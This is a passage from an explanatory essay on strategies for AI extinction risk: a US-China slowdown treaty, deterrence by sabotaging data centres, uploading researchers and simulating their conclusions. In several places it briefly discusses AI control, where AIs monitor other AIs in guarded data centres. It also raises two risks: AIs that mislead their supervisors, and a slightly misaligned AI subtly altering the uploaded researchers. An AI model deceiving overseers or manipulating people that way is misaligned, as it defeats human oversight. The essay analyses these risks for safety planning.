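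MIRI's treaty is meant to meet the condition in that exception. Scher and colleagues use Yudkowsky's reasoning to explain why controlling data centres is not enough and the treaty must also restrict research. His argument still applies against a pause by only a few companies or countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they estimate somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years.

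By the time MIRI began moving towards policy work in mid-2023, its leaders had decided that their alignment research had largely failed, so a halt could be the better bet even if it looked unlikely. That year, hundreds of prominent people also signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which may have made persuading governments seem less hopeless. Scher and colleagues still say that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They propose building up to the treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency.

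The treaty also falls a little short of Yudkowsky's condition, because it would let factories keep making chips under supervision and developers keep training smaller models. Scher and colleagues admit that it might not last as long as necessary. World leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds a superintelligence and the risk of building one themselves. Even a treaty that held for 30 years would only delay the deadline, unless somebody solved alignment by then. But a treaty that also held back algorithms would answer part of Yudkowsky's objection to bombing the chip factories, which was that the danger would return within a generation, partly because algorithms would have improved.

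### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's delay, wants to slow the AI race rather than halt it. Its *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes "Plan A", a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

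Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave the deal's four principles in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The deal would gain time by forbidding an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and make it much faster. Companies would publish how they train their models. The deal would let several companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Each side could undo the other's progress if the deal collapsed.

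Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the two countries would check on each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. The group expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, and 80,000 Hours reports that it would add about 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

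If the total were 50 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 750,000, half as many as in the Colossus 2 data centre. If they could all work together, they would exceed MIRI's upper limit on training in less than half an hour. MIRI's team argues that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the total. The Plan A team cares more about whether a secret project could overtake the public ones, and expects that to take more than a decade with so few chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes the group's estimate that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing if it started a year before the deal. The group is 80 percent confident in that range.

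In the story, AIs reach the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and the two countries then keep them at that level. Large numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where other AIs monitor them. If they have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue. Governments hand some powers to AIs and allow a superintelligence only after alignment is solved. Meanwhile, the economy grows faster than any country's ever has, and the United States pays everyone an income, since only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

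Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer than 2040. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, until Russia's war in Ukraine undermined the last of them, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Secret projects would also narrow the gap with legal ones, and better algorithms would eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous model.

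The Plan A team does not expect governments to adopt the plan. In late July 2026, the team put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thought that even if it happened, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. In a comment under the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a team member gave about a 50 percent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken before a secret project could reach expert-level AI, or by 2040. The same person gave about a 10 percent chance that such a project would reach that level undetected by 2040.

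### The critics of Plan A

With the odds of a breakdown that high, its consequences matter a great deal. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, objected that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", because factories would continue to make chips for years while rules kept developers from using them to speed up AI research. If the rules then failed, the race would restart with far more computing power. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the stock of computing power would increase more than a hundredfold in five years.

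Kokotajlo's answer is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's data centres, or each could build its own where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for instance, and China in Canada. The group calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Both governments would openly arrange in advance for something like the melting of the GPUs, but only of those built after the deal. This might work if both sides lost their new chips at the same time. But a government that had decided to break the deal would have a strong reason to disable the switch its rival held first.

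Others would rather limit how many chips are built. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips severely, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thought this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Larsen also lists, as a topic for further research, a version of Plan A that limits computing instead of algorithms, and notes that such limits would be easier to enforce.

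Critics disagreed most sharply about open research. One argued that AI has advanced mainly because researchers published their discoveries, as Google did with the transformer, so making companies publish everything would speed up the progress Plan A is meant to slow. This critic wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading new methods. Defenders replied that the plan does restrict research on algorithms, and that secrecy is also dangerous because, if only American and Chinese officials could watch each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient algorithm and either could secretly run it.

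*Total research transparency would be nice* supports openness because people could then find out which practices are dangerous and stop them. Publication would also make it harder for a company to give its AI secret loyalties. These advantages are real while training a dangerous model still takes a big data centre, but they would matter little after somebody had published a way to do it on a few chips. MIRI's team has the stronger argument on that point. Nobody knows how likely such a discovery is, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in efficiency came from methods that help mainly at large scale, which makes it less likely.

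A participant in Mowshowitz's discussion doubted that the plan's midway pause would work. This person argued that millions of AIs as able as the best human experts would produce a superintelligence within a few years, and that no political order could contain them. The team member replied that all research on legal chips would be regulated and visible, and that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. This reply addresses cheating by people but not AIs that mislead their supervisors, so the plan depends on guards and monitoring that have never had to contain anything comparable.

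Several readers doubted that China would sign. One thought it would accept equality with the United States but not a deal that made American superiority permanent, and another added that the United States would insist on staying ahead. Alexander expects China to sign, because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Kokotajlo compares the deal to the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he imagined hundreds of American and Soviet officials in constant contact, even though the two countries did not trust each other and the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. But those allies had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers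 learn so much from American ones that slowing the Americans slows both.

The group also sketched a complete shutdown, called Plan S, and told a critic that it might be better than Plan A. Mowshowitz reports that the group preferred Plan A because it expected a shutdown to be less stable, without steady progress or new wealth to keep people committed. A shutdown would also make cheating more rewarding, since a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is worth much more when nobody else has any.

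One critic answered that the extra time would be for enhancing human intelligence, one of Arbital's original candidates for a pivotal act, so that smarter people could decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo thought it nearly impossible to raise the intelligence of most of the population within 30 years, and worried that a small group of enhanced people might build a superintelligence faster. The critic suspected that their underlying disagreement was about how hard alignment is, and this seems right. Someone who expects alignment to take expert-level AIs a few years can accept a deal with an even chance of lasting until 2040, but someone who thinks humanity is nowhere near a solution needs a halt with no end date.

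### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might also hold each other back without an agreement. This idea was proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it gain complete dominance, and that because every country knows this, none would try to gain it. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other.

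Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that MAIM would need upkeep, as nuclear deterrence did. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's attack. Under MAIM, each side would have to make it widely known that it was ready to sabotage AI projects, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. States would improve their cyberweapons so that they would not need bombs, stop chip smuggling so that less predictable groups could not build AI, and perhaps use AI to carry out inspections.

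The plan works only if countries can see what their rivals are doing. Barnett and Scher pointed out that security at the AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the work and disrupt it. Monitoring may be possible while the most advanced training takes many thousands of chips. It gets harder when the important step is a new algorithm, or a decision to use existing AIs for AI research, because the data centre looks the same from outside. A government will attack harmless projects if it acts on every suspicion, but may be too late if it waits for proof.

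*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that doesn't think AI could give a rival decisive power won't understand why somebody is attacking its data centres and may retaliate. According to the paper, such deterrence would also probably be temporary, since chips and algorithms will continue to improve. The paper concedes that an unrestrained race to AGI raises the risk of escalation too. If the deterrence did last several years, it might make misalignment more likely, because countries would want AIs that strongly favour their own side and police its rivals.

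Sabotage would also have to be repeated, because chipmakers could replace a loss on the scale of Stuxnet's, about a ninth of the total, in about six weeks. A government that relied on damage alone would be attacking a nuclear-armed rival several times a year. MAIM therefore has to work mostly by deterrence, and nobody can test beforehand whether the threat is frightening enough. A laboratory that used its AI to stop its rivals would also risk retaliation, and it would have no army. Unlike a laboratory, states could use the threat of sabotage to bring each other to negotiations. Barnett and Scher hope that such a standoff would lead to an agreed off switch.

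### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies used an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would resemble part of MIRI's off switch. By mid-September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments of their own, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

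In November, Amodei outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and impose the wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. It would also let the government block risky training, which would give the United States an off switch for its own developers, though Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has already called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

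Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI, but he did not list a limit on computing. The independent checks could help to build the transparency that MIRI wants as an early stage.

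The United States and China have made more progress on talking about AI than on restraining it. At a summit in September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese government called it "AI".

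Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without going into a definition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the next day that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work.

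MIRI's staged version would begin with confidence-building steps such as a hotline and regular meetings. Both MIRI's treaty and Plan A would then require the United States and China to show each other where their AI chips are and to supervise the supply of new ones together. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

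## Scanning human researchers and running them at high speed

Destroying chips and signing treaties would both slow down the people who build AI. Arbital also describes a way to speed up the people trying to make AI safe. A very capable AI would help copy human researchers into computers, where they could think much faster than anyone outside. Such a copy, usually called an upload or a whole brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does.

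### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times human speed

In Arbital's example, the developers have a "behaviorist" AI, which they keep from modelling human minds in any detail but which can build molecular machines. Its operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. The AI works out how to build one without simulating whole human brains as tests. The operators then upload about fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal human speed.

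At that speed, each researcher lives through about 27 years in a day. After about 37 days, each has lived a thousand years, and the group has 50,000 years of combined experience. Even a three-month lead over other developers, the shortest in Yudkowsky's best case, would give each researcher about 2,500 years.

Uploading would not save the world by itself, because the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. Arbital counts it as pivotal because it would relieve the time pressure that could otherwise decide the outcome. The fifty would have centuries of subjective time to check one another's work before a competitor finished its next training run, rather than having to hurry at the same speed as everyone else in the race.

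Supporters also like that the plan coerces nobody. It doesn't destroy other laboratories' chips or attack any government, and it scans only volunteers. But this also means that every other AI project can continue. If the researchers found a solution, somebody would still have to build an aligned AI with it and protect the world from developers who ignored it.

Uploading would help most if alignment is mainly a problem of theory, and much less if people have to learn about AIs by training them and seeing what they do. To the uploads, an experiment that takes an hour on an ordinary computer would seem to last 14 months, and a month-long training run would seem to last more than 800 years. They could run only slightly more experiments than living researchers with the same chips.

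The researchers would also be running on a machine that an AI had designed. A slightly misaligned AI could make them a little more trusting or a little less curious, and they might not notice. Their operators could slow them to normal speed and have old colleagues interview them, which would reveal a large change of character but probably not a subtle one.

### The computing power for fifty uploads

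*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain at various levels of detail. The simplest plausible model is a spiking neural network, in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The paper estimates that running this model for one person at normal speed would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. That figure may be ten times too low, since the numbers listed for it (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection at each step, and 1,000 steps a second) multiply to 10¹⁹. For a model that divides every neuron into compartments and follows the electrical currents between them, the estimate is 10²² operations per second.

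Simulating fifty people at 10,000 times normal speed takes 500,000 times as much computing as simulating one person at normal speed. With the spiking model, this comes to 5 × 10²³ operations per second, or 500 million chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. The world has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of that number.

Other estimates give very different totals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a model with five compartments per neuron would need about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. A study for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving arrived at only about 10¹⁵, but it estimated how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does by any method, including methods that don't copy a particular person.

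| Model of the brain | Operations per second for one person at normal speed | Chips for fifty people at 10,000 times that speed | Compared with the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program that can do the brain's tasks | 10¹⁵ | 500,000 | 1 percent |
| Simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 500 million | 10 times |
| Five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 7 billion | 140 times |
| Detailed electrical model | 10²² | 5 trillion | 100,000 times |

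A 2026 memo on LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, adjusts these figures in both directions. (Claude, an AI model, helped with many of its estimates, which are rough.) Most of an H100's speed comes from circuits that suit AI but not brain simulation, so only about a fifteenth of the 10¹⁵ operations are usable. But most neurons are silent at any moment, so a program that updates a connection only when a signal arrives could run the five-compartment model with 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. With both adjustments, the fifty researchers would need 2 to 7.5 billion chips. At the recent growth rate, the world's stock would reach that size in four or five years.

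More chips would not be enough, however, because a brain model advances in steps of about a tenth of a millisecond, and each step depends on the one before. At 10,000 times normal speed, a step has to finish in 10 nanoseconds, during which light travels three metres. The chips for one upload fill a large building, so a signal could not cross it in time. Signals between real neurons take around a millisecond, which might let distant chips exchange messages less often, but each message would still have only 100 nanoseconds to arrive, during which light travels 30 metres. According to the memo, uploads on present hardware could run at up to about five times human speed, and no number of such chips would get them past 100 times.

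An upload running at five times human speed would take 200 years to do a thousand years of thinking. Each upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly to hold the state of its synapses (the junctions between neurons) in memory. Fifty uploads using 20,000 chips each would occupy about 2 percent of the world's stock and cost about $17.5 billion a year at $2 per chip-hour. They would be equivalent to 250 living researchers, whom the operators could hire for far less.

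Arbital's speed is still physically possible. Light crosses a space the size of a human head in about half a nanosecond, so a very compact computer could meet the deadline. But the AI would have to invent and manufacture that computer, presumably with the same kind of molecular engineering it would need to melt GPUs. If it could not, the uploads would depend on ordinary chips, and a team that had destroyed the world's chips would have nothing to run the uploads on. The team could spare its own data centres, but then its chip-destroying machines would have to distinguish the team's chips from everyone else's, and every government would know which buildings to seize. A treaty that keeps existing chips in monitored data centres fits much better with uploading.

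### From a brain to a working copy

An emulation has to reproduce the causes of a person's behaviour as well as the behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues compare it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

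The first step is the scan, which kills the person. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. No method can do this to a living brain. Hospital scanners cannot distinguish single neurons, and light microscopes can image only a millimetre or so below the surface. The memo expresses doubt that even a superintelligence could find a harmless way, because some physical signal would have to carry several petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) out of the tissue without damaging it. However, that doubt is not based on a close look at nanomachines inside the brain, which Arbital's AI might use.

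The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, surgically removed from a patient with epilepsy. It is roughly a millionth of a human brain, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

Expansion microscopy, a newer method, may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the one in nappies and let it swell to about twenty times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve synapses, and coloured dyes show which proteins are present, something electron microscopes mostly cannot do. According to the memo, 16,000 such microscopes could scan a human brain in a year for about $4 billion. This assumes engineers can combine the speed of the fastest existing instrument with the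 sharpness of a much slower one.

Next, software traces each neuron through the images and finds its connections, producing a wiring map called a connectome. People then correct the software's mistakes, which used to be the most expensive part. In the human sample, reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron and had finished only 104 of about 16,000 by 2025. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a Google program called PATHFINDER has cut the human work about eightyfold. The remaining work would still occupy two million people for a year, but AI keeps getting better at this kind of work.

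Complete connectomes exist only for very small animals, including a worm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly. The map of a female fly's brain took five years and has about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a complete map of a male fly's brain. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map covers more than 166,000 neurons when the rest of the central nervous system is included. It also reports that software engineers quickly got a model of it to run the video game *Doom*. In mice, the largest finished volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, or 0.2 percent of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim to map 2 to 3 percent.

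The third step is to turn the map into equations that describe how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers set the numbers in these equations by recording neurons in living animals, but the most anyone has recorded at once is about 80 percent of the neurons in young zebrafish and half in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues think that such recordings will probably never be possible in people. Modellers will instead have to infer how a human neuron behaves from its shape and its proteins, using rules learned from small animals. There is some evidence that they can. In the mouse cortex, for instance, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

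Learning is much harder to model than moment-to-moment activity. Synapses change over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days, through chemistry that no one can observe at high resolution without destroying the tissue. Most whole-brain models therefore keep every connection fixed. A copy of a researcher built this way might behave plausibly for a few minutes, but it would be useless for research because it could not remember the beginning of a long argument by the time it reached the end.

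The most advanced fly models have this defect. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of the 139,255 neurons in a fly's brain to a simulated body in March 2026. The body walked, turned and groomed its antennae, but the model cannot form memories. An earlier model from the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced how a fly responds to sugar, but most of the virtual brain had to stay silent to avoid interfering.

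In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a human-sized model of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, at between a 65th and a 119th of normal speed. Schons explains that they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The GPUs spent most of their time waiting for messages from one another. To reach Arbital's speed, even this simplified brain would have to run about a million times faster. Progress is also slower than the growth in processing power suggests, because processing power has roughly tripled every two years while the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold.

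Finally, someone has to check that the copy is faithful. Brains are noisy, so no copy will match the original's signals exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting any difference smaller than the brain's own variation from one occasion to the next. One recent test has a model predict thirty seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity from the preceding ten. Another proposal is to check whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one in unfamiliar surroundings. The field has no agreed standard, and neither test would show whether a copy of a physicist still had good judgment after twenty years.

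### When uploads could arrive

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought computers would be fast enough for human emulation before the middle of the century, if it only required modelling the brain's electrical activity. Forecasts have changed little since. Schons, who led the work on the 2025 report, expects a convincing mouse emulation for about $1 billion in the 2030s and a human one for tens of billions by the late 2040s. He calls this optimistic, and says the costs could be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human simulation a few decades away.

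Even then, Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. The fifty-researcher plan, however, requires copies of particular people, including their knowledge. Scientists at Stanford University also plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that questions remain about whether it is feasible or useful.

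Since AGI will probably arrive long before any of these dates, what matters is how quickly an AGI could finish the job. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it would take six months if everything worked the first time, and more likely over a year. An AGI could trace neurons and design experiments very quickly, but other steps would stay slow. Neurons grown in a dish to study learning need one to three months to mature, and preparing the tissue takes several weeks however many robots help. A careful team would also emulate at least one mouse, and perhaps a monkey, before killing a person to scan their brain, since a scan that missed an important protein could not be repeated on the same brain.

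Even in Yudkowsky's best case, the lead is at most two years, and a year or more of preparation would use up at least half of it. Uploads running at five times human speed could not make up for the lost time, but at Arbital's speed they could still do a thousand years of work in the last five weeks. So the plan's chances depend almost entirely on whether the AI can build much faster computers.

The other way to make uploading work is to gain time by different means. According to the memo, uploads would have a role only if the world had agreed to a moratorium on more advanced AI. The memo's estimate is about a 1 percent chance that there will be a moratorium and that uploads will also be useful during it. That number is little more than a guess. But because uploading does depend on a moratorium, it is a possible use of the time gained and can't replace the moratorium itself.

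### Brain-like AI and unfinished copies

Arbital also includes a brain scan in its list of existential catastrophes, because the scan that could produce trustworthy researchers could also help somebody build the misaligned AI they were meant to guard against. If the scan were detailed enough to show the tiny packets of chemicals inside each synapse, somebody might work out the algorithms of the cortex and cerebellum and use them to build that AI.

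Some opponents of emulation research argue that because science advances piece by piece, researchers would learn to reproduce some of the brain's most powerful methods well before they could reproduce a person. AI companies would then adopt whatever worked. On this view, the research does harm until it completely succeeds, and most programmes would stall before then.

The usual reply is that a brain can be copied without being understood. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that a project needs a list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, and could have both without knowing how they produce intelligence. Steven Byrnes likewise argued in 2023 that mapping the brain's wiring looks good from the standpoint of AI risk. This is a fair defence of connectomes, but a weaker one of complete uploads. An upload cannot do research without the rules by which synapses learn, and those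 rules are what an AI company would want.

How much the objection matters depends on when the work happens. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation today would bring AGI forward by only about a day, since neuroscience now contributes little to AI progress. In Arbital's scenario, somebody has already built an AGI, and other developers are close behind with their own methods. A leaked brain algorithm would then add less danger than it would have in 2008.

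Another risk is that a team that did not know some of the rules might fill the gaps in an unfinished copy with machine learning, training it until it behaved sensibly. It is easier to train something to be useful than to make it work as a human does, so the result might act like the original person for half a minute and then slowly diverge because it learned in an inhuman way. It might still be very capable, but people would have lost their reason for trusting it, which was that it was a copy of somebody they trusted.

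Defenders have suggested a single closed project that publishes nothing until it has a complete upload. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people in the world who work directly on brain emulation, which makes secrecy easier than in AI. But the scan would need a factory's worth of microscopes and, by the memo's estimate, 1,500 to 4,000 workers, and even the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies. Anyone with a stolen upload could run as many copies of that researcher as their chips allowed, for any purpose.

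### The uploaded people

Small chemical changes can alter how people think. Antidepressants affect how people process emotions, sedatives such as Valium impair memory, and a difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects thinking style. According to the memo, an upload whose synapses followed slightly wrong rules would therefore resemble a person who had taken a drug for years. It would still be recognisable, but its moods and way of learning would differ. In the worst case, it would be "effectively drunk or insane".

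A perfect copy might not stay sane either. No human has lived for 200 years, let alone a thousand, and nobody knows whether a brain can keep storing memories for that long. The fifty would also be cut off from everyone else, because a one-minute conversation with someone outside would last a week for them unless they slowed down. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that uploads might be able to work in a crude virtual world, like a video game's, but would probably find it confining. They thought that long-term mental health might require a world that was hard to tell from reality. Providing one is among the easier problems, since the two estimated that it would take a few hundred trillion operations per second for each person at normal speed, a tiny amount compared with what simulating the brain would take.

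Even if the researchers remained healthy, their values could change. A group that argued among themselves for a thousand years might come to see the people outside as simple-minded, or might agree on a philosophy that no one else could understand. Their new views could still be right, since people who think carefully do change their minds. But people outside would be less and less able to tell whether the group had grown wiser or come to share a delusion.

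The operators could reduce this danger by running each researcher for, say, five years, keeping the written results, and starting again from a copy saved on the first day. Nobody would then drift very far, but each new copy would have to learn everything from its predecessors' notes, and some problems may be too hard for anyone to master in five years. Several groups could also work separately and compare their answers, which would reveal mistakes that they did not all share.

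The memo's writer questions whether people would be safer than an AI. Developers can inspect the internal workings of a language model far more easily than those of a brain, and will have put much more effort into testing the model. People have also often behaved badly when they had power and no supervision. This objection is strong if alignment is going well by then. If alignment is going badly, the operators would have an AI they trusted to build a scanner but not to do the research, and fifty familiar people would look much better.

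Whoever chose the fifty researchers, perhaps a committee, might select them for their skill in alignment research, their character, or their agreement with the committee, and each choice would affect which answer they reached. The candidates would also have to accept death, so many sensible people would refuse and some of the volunteers would be strange. Wei Dai objected that MIRI's plans gave too much power to a small group, and the same objection applies here. Fifty people who think 10,000 times faster than everyone else would be very powerful, even if they had promised to do nothing but write papers. Governments might reasonably fear what the uploads would be able to do a month later, even though the plan coerces nobody at first.

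The operators would also have power over the uploads, whom they could pause, copy, erase, or run in a world with nothing to do except work. The volunteers would have agreed to this in advance, but a person's consent may mean little after several centuries. The method of saved copies makes the problem worse, because it ends each researcher's life every few years, at least from the point of view of the copy that stops. The first uploads would probably contain errors, and a faulty copy of a person might be in terror or pain and unable to say so.

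A decent project could give uploads the right to stop, to live at a slower speed, and to refuse further copying. These protections would be expensive, since a retired upload occupies thousands of chips for as long as it lives. Uploads would also find it hard to enforce them from inside the machine. If the uploads came to distrust their operators, they could withhold results until they got better terms, and the operators might not be able to tell whether their answers were honest. The plan relies on people being easier to trust than AIs, so it works only if the operators treat the uploads in a way that keeps them trustworthy.

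### Making people smarter without a computer

Arbital's list of pivotal acts also includes making people more intelligent by biological means. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, have favoured this option more recently. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, and they have suggested that people could use the time to raise a generation clever enough to solve alignment. This would need neither an AGI nor many chips. The new researchers would be ordinary people who had grown up among others, so nobody would have to check whether a copy was faithful.

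The improvement would have to be very large. Arbital does not count an expensive treatment as enough if it adds five IQ points and is unreliable for people who are already very bright. Present methods would add even less. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have their embryos' genes tested and choose the embryo with the best score for intelligence, but Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the best of ten would add only about 2.5 points on average.

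Larger gains would require techniques that do not yet work in people. Laboratories might one day grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's own cells, which would let them repeat the selection over several generations in a few years. They might also edit hundreds of genes in one embryo. Either technique could cause harm that appears only as the child grows up, and the child could not have agreed to the risk. Editing adults' genes would be faster and would allow consent, but nobody can safely make so many changes in billions of neurons, and many of the genes involved probably act mainly while the brain is developing.

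Like uploading, enhancement leaves other developers free to continue, and it gives no advantage in speed. Kokotajlo's worry that a small group of enhanced people might build a superintelligence sooner also applies, because the abilities that help with alignment research also help with AI research. Supporters can answer that very intelligent people would see the danger more clearly, but many brilliant people today work on building AI even though they understand the argument that it is dangerous.

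The greatest difficulty is time. If the techniques were ready by 2030, which is very optimistic, the first children would be 25 in 2055. A halt would have to last until then, 15 years after Plan A would allow a superintelligence. It would also have to restrict progress in algorithms as well as chips.

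## Computing what human researchers would conclude

An AI that predicts people well enough might tell its operators what a group of researchers would conclude without scanning anyone's brain, so nobody would have to die. It could estimate their conclusions instead of running a full copy of each researcher, much as an old colleague can often guess what someone will say. The proposals differ mainly in what the AI should predict. In some, the predicted answer becomes the AI's goal, and in others it is a text, such as a paper on alignment, that people read and use.

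### A goal that someone would write after centuries of thought

"Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what to value, instead of a list of values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned this into an exact definition. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would "not obviously lead to terrible consequences" if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

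The definition starts with a volunteer who sits in a closed room with a computer, which records everything the volunteer sees and types. It models this person as the simplest program that would have produced the same outputs from the same inputs. It then connects this program to an imaginary environment with vast computing power and as much time as the simulated person wants. The simulated person can think for centuries, write software, and eventually output a single number, U. The AI's goal is to make U as large as possible. U can depend on what the AI does, because the simulated person could write a program that works out the effects of the AI's actions and rates them.

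Nobody could ever run this calculation. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but impossible to count in practice. Mathematicians can still estimate that number very closely, because about one in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime. An AI would also have to estimate U, but no theorem describes what a person would decide after centuries of thought. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as its makers could reason about the definition as they do. It would understand roughly what the definition was for, and realise that it could learn about the likely answer by watching people or asking them.

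He also thought that small errors in the model of the person would do little harm. A model with part of the mind wrong would soon mispredict the record and be ruled out. The person in the imaginary environment would not have to write down everything that humans value, and could instead give an instruction such as "when the time comes, ask people", which would still work despite many small mistakes.

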